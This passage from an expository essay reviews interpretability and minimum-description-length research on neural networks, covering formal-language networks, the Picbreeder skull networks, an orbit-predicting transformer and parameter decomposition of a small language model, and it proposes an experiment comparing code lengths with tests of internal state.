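In networks small enough for researchers to work out what every unit does, a short description and an orderly mechanism do seem to go together. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, studied networks that process formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. In the simplest language, each string is a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's. Others contain correctly matched brackets, nested sums, or toy English sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". The network reads a string one symbol at a time and gives a probability for each possible next symbol.

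### Networks selected for shortness

Abudy and colleagues scored each network by the length of a two-part code for the network and its training strings. The network's part of the code lists its units and connections and writes every weight as a fraction. A weight of 0.1, or 1/10, therefore has a shorter code than a weight of 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000.

Ordinary training often penalizes either the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1) or the sum of their squares (L2). Neither penalty limits how much information the weights hold. In principle, a network could store its entire training text in the digits of one small weight.

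For each language, the search began with random networks and one "golden" network that already gave the right probabilities. A genetic algorithm then mutated copies of the networks and kept those with better scores. Abudy and colleagues ran it with the two-part code, with L1, with L2, and with no penalty except a cap of three times the golden network's length. For four of the six languages, the selected networks had these lengths in bits, with the distance of their test scores from the theoretical optimum in brackets:

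| Language | Golden network | Two-part code | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal runs of a's and b's | 139 | 139 (0.1%) | 460 (0.2%) | 600 (11.4%) | 430 (13.0%) |
| Two kinds of bracket | 579 | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) | 1,757 (12.5%) |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 (−0.4%) | 1,268 (1.0%) | 1,200 (1.4%) | 3,004 (7.0%) |
| Toy English | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) | 2,625 (39.4%) |

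Abudy and colleagues report that some of the networks selected by the two-part code in effect contain counters and stacks. A counter can go up with every a and down with every b, and a stack can hold the brackets that are still open, in order. Because these states track the string as the network reads it, they come close to a model-like mechanism, although the network uses them for only one query, the next symbol. Since the network runs in the form the code describes, the decoder can't do the counting in advance, the way it did the subtraction for the grid robot's stored moves.

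Every run in the experiment had a golden network to start from, so the results show that the two-part code preserves or shortens such mechanisms, but not that a search would find them. Several of the golden networks came from earlier searches, including those in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), which is some evidence that a search can find them. In that paper, minimising only the network's length left a network with no hidden units or connections, and minimising only the length of the data produced a large network that had fitted accidental patterns in the training set.

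Pressure for shortness can also damage a correct network. In toy English, the selected network is less than half as long as the golden one and encodes the training sentences slightly better, but it assigns zero probability to at least one correct next word in the test set. The training sample did not contain enough evidence to justify the extra bits needed to encode the full grammar.

A long code doesn't mean that the mechanism is gone. Abudy and colleagues also applied gradient descent to networks that started with golden weights. For the a's and b's, the approximate description length of the weights rose from 274 bits to more than 5,500, while the test score stayed within 0.5% of the optimum. Gradient descent had probably turned simple fractions into long decimals and left the counter mostly unchanged.

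Gradient descent cannot directly optimize this two-part code, because the length of a fraction's encoding jumps as the weight changes. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) plots the penalties around an optimal network and shows that the L1 and L2 surfaces are smooth, while the description-length surface is highly irregular. The positive evidence therefore comes from networks of a few hundred bits, about a hundred million times smaller than a language model.

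### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two larger networks that behave the same but came from different kinds of search. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a screen of 15. A small network draws each picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning a colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input.

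One line of breeding produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network that draws it into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two networks' pictures look identical. Each hidden unit has a value at every pixel, so one can view its activity as a picture too.

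In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth, and the whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network's units form an irregular patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the output. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights in the bred network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every such change distorted the picture in a meaningless way.

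They call the trained network's organisation fractured because separate mechanisms produce the two halves of the face, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others.

Features in the trained network might be spread over combinations of units, in which case it could be just as orderly without single units showing it. Kumar and colleagues therefore also examined combinations, using principal component analysis, and moved the weights in random directions. The bred skull still varied in sensible ways and the trained one did not. For these pictures, this is fairly good evidence that the trained network is less orderly, but the cause of the difference remains uncertain. Picbreeder's networks began small and grew, and they had no fixed target. Either of these could have produced the order.

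The comparison uses pictures and weight changes and does not measure description length. The trained network learned from the bred network's output, so a decoder that has the bred network, the random seed and the training program can rebuild it. Its Kolmogorov complexity therefore exceeds the bred network's by at most the length of that program and seed, however disorderly its units are. A code that uses only the finished weights might give a much larger difference, because many connections in the bred network's layered version merely copy a value. The trained network, though fractured, may therefore count as short or long depending on the code.

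### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

A network can also be far too small to store its training data as a table, predict well, and still fail a test for the expected model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Listing all the training coordinates would take about 255 billion bits, more than 70 times what the parameters occupy at 32 bits each. On solar systems outside the training set, the predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

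Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics by training it further on 100 small datasets and examining how it extrapolated. In each dataset, the answer was a simple function of the quantities in Newton's laws (masses, relative positions and relative velocities). If the transformer relied on these quantities, it should give similar answers for solar systems in similar states. Instead, it often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

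The researchers also trained the network to predict the force on each planet, then used a program to search for a formula that summarised its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. For one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. The search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true state as its input.

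The comparison may be somewhat unfair because the comparison model received the masses directly, while orbits contain little information about a planet's mass. The force depends on that mass, but the mass hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier sun. The difference in inputs can't be the whole explanation, though, because three of the five formulas also leave out the distance, which can be calculated from the coordinates.

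The result also does not show that the transformer has no model of any kind. Kepler could predict orbits from ellipses without a theory of force, and a network that tracked each planet's place on its ellipse would have a model of orbits. Vafa and colleagues test for one particular world model. They test how the network adapts to further training, but do not examine its internal states or measure how many bits describe it. Further training might not use a state that the network represents.

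Vafa and colleagues' experiments with the board game Othello suggest that a network may learn something other than the full state of the board. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal moves. The researchers then gave them new tasks that assigned an arbitrary 0 or 1 to each board position. Two games that lead to the same board should get the same answer. A transformer gave matching answers in about 70% of cases, whether or not it had first been trained on Othello.

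A network trained to reconstruct the board often got some squares wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. It seemed to recover only as much of the board as it needed for the next move. A transformer can attend to all earlier moves at every step, so it doesn't need to maintain a complete board between steps. Recovering only part of the board is an efficient way to do the training task, and a penalty on length alone would not push the network to represent the rest.

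### Counting the parts used on each input

A more direct approach measures the length of the mechanism instead of the length of the weight file. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, aims for simple components and for the network to need as few of them as possible on any one input. It measures simplicity by rank. A rank-one matrix responds to one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output, and a matrix of higher rank is a sum of several such matrices.

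In slightly simplified notation, the number of bits for an input x is

$$L(x) = \sum_{c \text{ active on } x} \left(\log_2 C + \alpha\, r_c\right),$$

where C is the number of components, r_c is the total rank of component c across all layers, and α is the number of bits used to record one strength of activation. Suppose there are 1,024 components and α is 8. Two rank-one components that always act together take 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits. Merging them into one component of rank two takes 10 + 16 = 26 bits, because the description has to name only one. The formula thus favours grouping parts that work together, even if they lie in different layers.

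Braun and colleagues tested the method, which uses approximations to this formula, on three toy networks with known mechanisms. One of the networks computes more functions than it has neurons. The method recovered the mechanisms of all three with small errors.

The formula counts the bits needed to name components but not the bits needed to write them down, so the components belong to the decoder. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes how a lookup table of the training data could exploit this. The table has one component for each training input, which by itself reproduces the network's output on that input, and one last component that makes the sum equal the original weights. With a million inputs, naming the right component takes only 20 bits. This decomposition reproduces every output but reveals nothing about the network.

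To exclude such a table, a test must require that the components an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination, not just all together. If the invented components for a few other inputs are left on, they will normally spoil the output, so the decomposition fails. Components that reflect real parts of the network should pass, because a part that is irrelevant to an input should not affect the output whether it is left on or removed.

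There are too many combinations to try, so Bushnaq and colleagues use an optimiser to search for the most damaging ones during training. They applied this version, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method split 24 weight matrices into rank-one pieces, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average the model needed 205 of them, about 2%, at each position in a text. By the formula above, naming those pieces takes about 2,700 bits per position, not counting the bits needed to record their strengths.

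Many of the pieces have a recognisable function. Two work together to detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". Another helps complete emoticons, and Bushnaq and colleagues edited it by hand so that the model more often predicted the letter "o" in emoticons. This one change affected many related predictions, much as changing a fact in Aunt Bertha's program would. They picked this example because it looked easy, and the edit had some side effects.

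The account of the model is incomplete. The original model has a loss of 2.71, but running only the pieces that each input supposedly needs raises the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original reached after about a tenth of its training. The protection against tables is also partial. Searching for a damaging combination made the output diverge from the original by 0.83 after 20 steps and by 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from many irrelevant parts, but they can't yet say how much robustness is enough.

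Even an accurate decomposition would not make L(x) a measure of how model-like a network is. Suppose the grid robot's table consists of 9,900 rank-one components, one for each pair of start and goal. With α at 8, each move takes about 21 bits to describe. If the subtracting robot has four rank-one components and uses all of them every time, each move takes 40 bits, so the formula gives the table the shorter description. The decomposition is more informative than this total because it shows that the table uses each component for only one pair, while the subtracting robot uses all of its components for every pair.

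Bushnaq and colleagues regard the description length of the parameters in use as a proxy. They want a short description of the computation, including how components interact, but they know of no general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

### Later methods and duplicate parts

Researchers have since tried to make decomposition use less compute and easier to interpret. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes weights and activations together, so that each piece of the weights can be described by the features it reads and writes. It applies the method to a well-known circuit that identifies which person a sentence refers to. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan et al., 2026) replaces all of a model's attention and feed-forward matrices with sparse factors, and also offers a version that needs no data. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic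 Parameter Decomposition* groups pieces from different layers if they tend to matter on the same inputs, and tests the grouping on synthetic models with known circuits.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) identifies a problem with using these methods to look for a unified model. If a network has two mechanisms that do the same job, one may be enough to reproduce its output, so a search for the fewest parts can leave the other out. In a toy model with built-in redundancy, the decomposition missed many parts. The paper also reports preliminary evidence of the same problem in a decomposition for CSS, a language for styling web pages, but not in one for two Python libraries.

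Kumar and colleagues call a network fractured when it contains several copies of the same mechanism. A decomposition that keeps one copy and drops the rest could make such a network look unified. Requiring a short description of the mechanism can therefore hide the duplication that an inspection should find.

### Looking up one part at a time

*You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* objects to ZIP because it lacks local access. The post proposes that understanding requires local access as well as compression. It borrows the idea of a locally decodable code, an error-correcting code that lets one recover any single bit of a message by reading only a few bits of the code, even if some of the code is corrupted.

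According to the post, no such code works with a single query, and with two queries the code's length must grow exponentially with the message's length. The standard two-query code stores the XOR of every subset of the message's bits, so encoding a 20-bit message takes more than a million bits. To recover one bit of the message, the reader picks a random subset and looks up its XOR, then looks up the XOR of the same subset with that bit added or removed. The two values differ exactly when the bit is 1.

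This trade-off comes from protection against errors, so the post's suggestion that it might reflect a limit on understanding itself seems doubtful. Anyone can read any bit of an uncoded message with one query and no extra length, as long as nothing has corrupted it. Compressed files can offer local access too. A commenter observes that ZIP's method is fairly easy to adapt for this, and the Syzygy chess tables already return single results, although their stored part contains no model of chess.

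Another commenter asks why locality in the original file should matter. The parts of a good explanation may not correspond to neighbouring numbers in a weight file. A commenter instead suggests compression into parts with clear interfaces, so that people can reason about each part without unpacking the rest.

Parameter decomposition fits this suggestion better than a locally decodable code does, because it chooses parts by their effect on the output, wherever their weights are stored. Local access also matters for the definition of a model-like mechanism, but there the queries are about the subject being modeled rather than the weights. For example, the subtracting robot can give its distance from the goal immediately. Retrieving its 500th weight just as quickly would not make its mechanism more like a model.

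### Many shallow circuits

Large language models might be compact and general without having one unified model of their subject. A March 2026 LessWrong post describes them as huge collections of small circuits, each limited in depth by the network's number of layers. In this description, the circuits overlap in the same weights, correct one another's errors and pass results along in a common format. The network selects suitable circuits for each input, roughly like looking up a row in a table. The post cites models' tendency to try one strategy after another while making little use of what went wrong before.

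The author's very speculative guess is that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion such circuits. A trillion 16-bit parameters hold 16 trillion bits, or 0.016 bits for each of a quadrillion circuits. If each circuit needed 100 bits of its own, at most 160 billion would fit. A larger collection is possible only if the circuits are mostly different combinations of shared parts, and the more they share, the less the collection resembles a table.

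Critics replied that shallow circuits can combine into something deeper. Logic gates are about as shallow as a circuit can be, and enough of them together can implement any program. A model that writes out its reasoning can chain many passes through the network, and each pass can use internal states from earlier positions as well as the words written so far. One critic pointed out that human thoughts may come from equally crude mechanisms. Another thought the original description was too vague to support firm conclusions.

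One participant in the discussion connected the idea to Kumar and colleagues' fractured networks, and another suggested why training might produce such networks. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to improve each training example, which may favour narrow solutions. Evolution tests a mutation over a whole lifetime, so a mechanism useful in many situations has a larger advantage. The skull bred on Picbreeder fits this explanation, but the site's visitors chose pictures for their looks, so the example can't separate the effect of evolution from that of human taste.

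The decomposed language model is also consistent with this account, because it uses about 2% of its pieces at a time. But the decomposition method favors using few pieces, so it would tend to find this pattern in any network that can be decomposed that way. The model also has only four layers.

A network could have one circuit for adding prices, another for adding ages and a third for adding distances. Each would work for numbers that never appeared in training, so none would be a lookup table. The three together would still have a short description. But correcting a mistake in one would leave the others unchanged, and no part of the network would represent addition in general.

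Counting bits is a poor way to detect such duplication in a large network. A thousand redundant copies of a 10,000-bit circuit take 10 million bits. That is less than 0.01% of the 128 billion bits in a model with eight billion parameters, and far less than the difference in bits between two ways of rounding its weights.

### An experiment on the same networks

None of these studies applies both several weight codes and a direct test of internal states to the same networks. Abudy and colleagues measure length carefully, but in tiny networks and with one type of code. Kumar and colleagues examine internal organisation, and Vafa and colleagues examine how networks adapt to new tasks, but neither compares these with code length. Parameter decomposition gives a length for the parts in use, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't compare it with other codes across networks that solve the same task in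 different ways.

A suitable experiment would train many networks to equal accuracy on a task with a known state, such as Othello or movement on a grid. It would vary the architecture and training method, and include some networks built by hand to contain a table or a model. For each network, researchers would measure the size after rounding, the requential code and the volume of equivalent weights, with the same limits on the decoder's computation. They would also count the components each network uses per input.

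To test internal states, researchers would need to change the represented position directly and see whether the next move, the distance to the goal and the answers to newly trained queries all change to match. Reading the state from the network's activity isn't enough because, as Vafa and colleagues point out, several different states may be readable, and reading them doesn't show which one the network uses. If networks with shorter codes passed this test more often at equal accuracy, that would support the inference for that task and those codes. The inference would fail there if patchwork networks had codes just as short.

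The two skull networks would make an easy first trial because they have the same architecture, produce the same picture, and differ internally in known ways.
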